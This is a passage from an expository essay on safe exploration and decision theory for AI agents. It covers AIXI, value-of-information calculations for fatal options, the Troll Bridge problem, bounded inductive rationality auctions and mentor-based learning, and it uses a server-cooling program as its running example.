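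The obvious solution is to give up the guarantee. One researcher wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make him fly, and never tested it. AIXI can also stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability that this step never comes. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward has risen to 99%. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.50 from the certain action, so the agent stops trying.

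Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, also prefers that an agent choose when to explore, based on the value of the information. An agent that explored at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if there was one. An agent that weighs the value of information might learn about everything except the actions it considers too risky. Demski presents this as a goal and hasn't proved it.

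For a fatal option, the value of information is easy to calculate. Suppose the new cooling setting is deadly with probability d, and using it once would show whether it is. If N days remain, trying it yields 6N × (1 − d) forecasts on average, and leaving it alone yields 5N. The program should therefore try it if d is below 1/6, or about 17%, however many days remain. With this calculation, the program doesn't have to be forced to test the setting, but d is still the conditional price that was stuck at 30%, and the calculation doesn't correct it.

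### Troll Bridge

An agent can sometimes use proofs instead of trials. In the five-and-ten problem, it could prove from its own source code that taking the $10 yields $10, and a market that accepted such proofs immediately would choose correctly. But Sam Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge* thought experiment shows that proofs can also make an agent certain that a harmless option would be disastrous.

The agent gets 10 points if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this many points" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

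The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, and that the axioms prove that crossing gives −10.
2. I cross only if I have found a proof that crossing gives 10, or at least 0.
3. The axioms then prove two different payoffs for something I actually do, so they contradict themselves.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
5. So if the axioms prove that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10.
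6. By *Löb's theorem*, whenever the axioms prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, they prove the claim itself. They therefore prove that crossing gives −10.

The agent finds this proof and does not cross. But if arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the agent could have crossed safely.

Some caution would be reasonable here, since no agent of this kind can prove that its own axioms are consistent, but the agent's certainty is strange. An agent that uses probabilities fares no better if it follows the *chicken rule*, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The rule keeps the agent from dividing by zero when it calculates a conditional probability. If the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of this rule, a similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would then refuse to cross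 for 10 points, even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

A logical inductor that explores can cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, then stop when it finds the proof that crossing leads to an explosion. If the explosion would destroy the agent, the probability it assigns to being destroyed if it crosses rises to nearly 1 without any evidence of danger. Once the agent stops crossing, the market calls off bets conditional on crossing, which might have corrected that probability.

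Demski discusses several ways out:

- **Ignoring logic.** An ordinary learning agent that doesn't look for proofs will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. An agent could also treat proofs as less than conclusive. Demski finds this unprincipled, because in every other case an agent does better by taking proofs seriously.
- **Separating "if I did" from "given that I do".** The agent can keep a *counterfactual* estimate of what crossing would bring, which doesn't have to follow from what it has proved. The proof then fails, because an agent that had proved crossing was bad might still cross.
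- **Changing the bets.** The market could treat a conditional bet as a basic contract with a refund, instead of building it from ordinary tickets. Its price might then follow the results of actual crossings even when a proof pointed the other way.

Demski argues that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones. Demski therefore favours having the agent calculate the two kinds of estimate separately, with the results coming to agree in practice. For example, both estimates could be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. They would differ only inside the proof's hypothetical reasoning, and that difference is enough to block the proof. Demski had not worked out a concrete version of this solution.

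If bets on a counterfactual carry no refund, the majority's opinion can settle them in place of an outcome. Demski shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1 and another holds $10 only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1 behind. The agent takes only the second box and gets $10. Most of the market's wealth belongs to traders who think the contents were fixed in advance, so the market's estimate is now that taking both boxes would have paid $11. A trader who bet that it would have paid only $1, because the predictor would have foreseen it, loses money for good. The same would seemingly happen with a bet without a refund on "the new setting would have destroyed the server".

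### Hypotheses that bid for control

In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader can keep the agent away from the $10 without risking anything. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this by replacing the market in conditional bets with an auction. The bidders are *hypotheses*, simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it.

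In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, while those that keep their promises can go on bidding.

Suppose the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 gives a reward of 1. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 breaks even every time it wins. A rich hypothesis that recommends the $5 can bet against the $10 only by outbidding that hypothesis, which means promising more than 0.5 and losing money in every round it wins.

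A good hypothesis may start with little money or have a run of bad luck, so each hypothesis also receives an allowance. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average amount paid out per round shrinks toward 0.

The auction satisfies a general criterion with two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the actions it recommends. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from these tests fall further and further short of the hypothesis's predictions.

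Applied to the server, the criterion is dangerous. Let the usual cooling setting give a reward of 0.5, and let the first hypothesis on the list recommend it and promise exactly that. Another hypothesis, Bold, recommends the new setting and promises 0.6. Bold wins the auction as soon as its allowance exceeds 0.5. (Ties go to the hypothesis that is higher on the list.)

| Bold's position on the list | Round in which the program tries the new setting |
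|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 52 |
| 4 | 1,675 |
| 5 | about 150,000 |

If the new setting is deadly, the program dies in that round. It may have excellent evidence for other hypotheses that predict this, but that evidence can't stop the test, because a hypothesis can lead the program to choose an option but can't rule one out. A different schedule would change when the tests happen, but the allowance has to grow without limit, so Bold always gets a turn eventually. Only an agent that already expected the maximum reward could avoid such tests, since no hypothesis could predict more. The No Heaven assumption excludes a similar case.

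A theorem about safe options doesn't help either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always gives at least a certain reward, the agent learns to average at least that reward. The usual setting gives a reward of 0.5 only while the server works, so the theorem no longer applies once a test has destroyed the server. If we represent death as an endless series of zero rewards, the auction still satisfies the criterion, and the dead program counts as rational.

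These conclusions about the server are inferences from the auction's rules. Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss fatal or irreversible tests, and their agents try only to maximise the reward from the current decision, whatever its effect on later ones. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld acknowledged that an agent with a completely disastrous hypothesis will occasionally make that disastrous decision, but he was assuming that the agent survives each time.

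Oesterheld also explained why a market for beliefs doesn't have this problem. A logical inductor can give an untested trader a tiny amount of money and track how its bets turn out, with little effect on prices. A decision can't be tried on such a small scale. If someone advises you to exercise more and you ignore the advice, you never find out whether it was right.

### Learning from a mentor, a simulator or another machine

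If the program can't safely try an option, it needs evidence from somewhere else. The approaches that Cohen and colleagues review include agents that penalise risk, agents that take only actions they can probably undo, agents that ask for help and agents that practise in simulation. To penalise risk or avoid irreversible actions, an agent must already have an estimate of the danger.

Their own design, *Mentee*, leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either chooses the action that looks best or lets the mentor choose, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of deferring falls to 0. Cohen and colleagues prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

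The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose on about 7% of steps. It did better than its mentor, and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own, it can also enter a trap if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. Letting a mentor choose actions may still be safer than letting one veto them, because a mentor might never take a complicated, dangerous series of steps itself, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent starts on it.

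A mentor who avoids an option also provides evidence about it. Suppose an engineer never uses a setting they know is deadly, but uses one they know is safe on a fifth of days. If the engineer takes over the cooling for ten days and never uses the new setting, the program should raise its probability that the setting is deadly from 30% to 80%, even though nothing has burned out. But if the engineer knows no more about the setting than the program does, their caution is not evidence.

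The program can try the setting in a simulator any number of times. The market survives every simulated fire, so it can settle bets on the result. But the simulator may leave out whatever makes the setting deadly. If it has a 20% chance of missing a real danger, a clean result lowers the estimated probability that the setting is deadly from 30% to 7.9%. Running the same simulation a thousand more times would not lower it further, because each run would miss whatever the first one missed.

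Trying the setting on another server of the same model avoids errors in the simulator, but it may destroy that server. The program's own server could also have a weakness that the others lack. Suppose a setting that is deadly on the program's own server has a 5% chance of being harmless on all the others. If the other server survived, the program's estimate of the probability that the setting is deadly on its own server would fall from 30% to 2.1%.

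The last two figures come from Bayes' rule, which here has the same form as the price formula for bettors who value money differently in different outcomes. In this case, m is the chance that the method would miss a real danger. The new setting is worth trying if the risk is below 17%, and both results are. If the setting allowed only 5.25 forecasts a day instead of 6, the limit would be 4.8%, and the program should try it after the test on the other server but not after the simulation alone.
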